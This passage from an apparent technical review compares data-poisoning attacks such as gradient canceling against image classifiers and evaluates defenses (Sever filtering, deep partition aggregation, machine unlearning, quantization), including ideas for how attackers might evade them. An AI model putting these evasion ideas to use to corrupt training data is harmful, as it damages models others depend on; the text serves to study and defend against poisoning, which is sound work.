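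This condition applies to any poison, including TGDA's, but the length of the clean gradient differs between attacks. TGDA leaves the victim close to a good model, where the clean gradient is nearly zero and the poison has little to cancel. GC targets a model that fits the clean data badly, so its poison has to cancel a much larger gradient. Poison that does a lot of damage in a small amount should therefore be the easiest to detect this way.

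The results at larger budgets fit this explanation. On the convolutional network, Sever removed 4.00 of GC's 9.55 points at a 3% budget, but only 3.55 of 20.10 points at 10% and 2.75 of 23.80 points at 100%.

Clipping poisoned images to valid pixel values limits the gradient each one can contribute, so they shift the model less and are harder for Sever to distinguish from clean images. At a 3% budget, Sever removed 14% of the clipped attack's damage on logistic regression, 30% on the fully connected network and 26% on the convolutional one. The unclipped poison still did more damage to all three models after filtering, so clipping is not a good way to evade Sever.

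Sever also left more than half of the damage from unclipped GC in place, although it removed about as many points as the attacker had added. It must have missed much of the poison and discarded clean images instead, possibly because clean images that the poisoned model misclassifies also have large gradients. The poisoned convolutional network was wrong on about 10% of the test images. If its error on the clean training images was similar, it misclassified about 4,400 of them, more than three times the number of poisoned images.

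Lu and colleagues conclude that GC still largely outperforms TGDA and gradient matching after clipping and filtering. In most of their results, GC with clipping and filtering lowers accuracy more than the other two attacks do with no defense. The exception is the fully connected network at a 3% budget, where clipped GC lowered accuracy by 2.26 points after Sever, compared with 2.82 points for undefended gradient matching.

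### Voting among many small models

Deep partition aggregation (DPA) limits the effect of poisoned images without identifying them. The developer splits the training set into *k* parts that share no images, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every test image. A poisoned image that the attacker adds ends up in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Unlike the filters in the table, this gives a guarantee. Changing one vote can shrink the winning class's lead by two, because the runner-up can gain the vote that the winner loses. An attacker who adds 336 images (0.8% of 42,000) cannot change a prediction whose winning class leads by more than 672 votes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a guarantee.

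Lu and colleagues tested GC against DPA at a budget of 0.8%, with 1,200 and 3,000 parts. They chose this budget so that about half of the test images would remain certified. Certified accuracy for the convolutional network was 47.22% with 1,200 parts and 50.01% with 3,000. Logistic regression had a certified accuracy of 49.23% with 3,000 parts.

DPA roughly halved the accuracy drop GC caused on logistic regression, from 8.25 points to 4.68 with 1,200 parts and 4.21 with 3,000. With the same numbers of parts, the drop fell from 2.25 points to 1.29 and 1.17 on the fully connected network, and from 2.77 to 1.66 and 1.52 on the convolutional network. The table shows the accuracies these drops imply.

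| Victim | Parts | Clean data, one model | Clean data, DPA | Poisoned data, one model | Poisoned data, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,200 | 92.35% | 91.33% | 84.10% | 86.65% |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 92.35% | 89.97% | 84.10% | 85.76% |
| Fully connected | 1,200 | 98.04% | 94.65% | 95.79% | 93.36% |
| Fully connected | 3,000 | 98.04% | 92.37% | 95.79% | 91.20% |
| Convolutional | 1,200 | 99.13% | 95.53% | 96.36% | 93.87% |
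| Convolutional | 3,000 | 99.13% | 93.15% | 96.36% | 91.63% |

(The last column subtracts the drop under DPA from DPA's own clean accuracy. Subtracting it from the single model's clean accuracy would make the poisoned networks more accurate under DPA than the clean ones.)

For the two networks, DPA lowers accuracy more than the attack does. It prevents about one point of damage but lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 to 6.0 points, because each small model learns from at most about 50 images. A single network trained on poisoned data is more accurate than DPA trained on clean data. Under attack, DPA improves accuracy only for logistic regression, by 2.55 points with 1,200 parts and 1.66 with 3,000. The defense would make more sense for a developer who fears a much stronger attack than GC at this budget, since DPA's guarantee covers every set of poisoned images of that size.

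Lu and colleagues note that the fraction of the damage DPA prevents roughly equals its certified accuracy. Both were 49% for logistic regression with 3,000 parts, but for the convolutional network with 1,200 parts, DPA prevented 40% of the damage and certified 47% of the images. Certification concerns the worst possible poison, so there is no obvious reason for the two figures to agree for one particular attack.

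### Removing poison after training

A developer may discover the poison only after training a model. Retraining without it solves the problem but can take a lot of computation. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training points by adjusting the existing model, using a fraction of the computation.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on several kinds of poison, allowing each method at most 10% of the computation used for the original training. The developer in these tests knows exactly which images are poisoned. For the GC experiments on CIFAR-10, they did not limit the pixel changes, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. This confirms the likely reason their GC poison did so much more damage than the valid images in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*.

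The table gives the ResNet-18's test accuracy after ten epochs of unlearning, for three shares of poison. Retraining without the poison reached 89.24%.

| Method | 1.5% poison | 2% poison | 2.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| CFk (further training of the last layers) | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
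| EUk (last layers retrained from scratch) | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The simplest method, continuing to train on the clean images, worked best. It brought accuracy to within 1.5 to 2.6 points of the retrained network, so the paper's title, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, fits gradient canceling less well than the other kinds of poison the paper covers. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to imitate the original on clean images and to differ from it on the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against indiscriminate poison, but in their results it recovered more than 14 points of accuracy at the largest share of poison.

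CFk and EUk made the network worse. Both retrain only the last three layers, but GC corrupts weights throughout the network, so the retrained layers still receive corrupted features. The limit on computation accounts for part of EUk's poor result. At the smallest share, its accuracy rose from 29% after two epochs to 50% after ten and was still rising when the test stopped. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the poison, reduced the network's accuracy to chance. GC poison has unusually large gradients, so this method may have pushed the weights much too far.

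Retraining remained the better choice even when computation was scarce. With only two epochs, it reached 87.04%, and no unlearning method exceeded 84.34%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poison is hard to unlearn. In logistic regression on image features, removing 384 poisoned points required a much larger change to the weights than removing 384 random clean ones. They also propose that poison moves the weights in directions that the clean data barely affect. They tested this with linear regression on artificial data in which only 50 of 1,000 input features varied much. The gradients on the clean data were almost at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison, so further training on those data could hardly correct it. This cannot explain most of the damage on CIFAR-10, which clean training removed quickly, but it may explain the last few percentage points.

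It is optimistic to assume that a developer knows all of the poison, as Sever's results show. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that if a developer identifies only some of the poison behind a backdoor, even retraining from scratch fails, because the remaining examples teach the new model the same trigger. Partial removal should work better against GC poison, since its effect depends on how much of it is left to oppose the clean gradient.

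Unlearning has also given mixed results on cruder poison, such as flipped labels. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels, all of which the developer has identified. One method, PGU, maintained test accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000. The method that best balanced accuracy and forgetting also pushes many of the network's weights toward zero.

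### Attackers who expect the defense

In almost all of these tests, the attacker made the poison for an undefended victim. pGAN is a partial exception, because its discriminator is meant to help the poison evade a filter that looks for unusual images, though not one that ranks images by loss. The DPA experiment also used ordinary GC poison, but DPA's certificate would hold even against an attacker who knew about the partition.

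Lu and colleagues suggest that TGDA might get past Sever if the attacker limited the singular value that Sever uses to find outliers, which measures how far the gradients spread in their main direction, but they did not build such an attack. A GC attacker has less freedom because the target and the budget fix the poison's average gradient. The attacker could still choose a target where the clean data have a smaller gradient, such as a less confident version of the same bad model. On MNIST, halving the target's weights made GC more damaging without a defense, but there is no result for such targets against Sever. Trying many targets would also be slow on a larger network, since Pawelczyk and colleagues say that making GC poison for a ResNet-18 takes about a week.

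Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, is the one defense here for which researchers redesigned the attack. Ordinary poison often has little effect on quantized networks. *On the Robustness of Neural Networks Quantization against Data Poisoning Attacks* adapted the attack to account for quantization, which increased the accuracy drop in a number of setups, by as much as 90%. That increase is relative to a drop that may be small. A drop of 1 point, for example, would become 1.9 points, so a quantized network could still lose less accuracy than an ordinary one.
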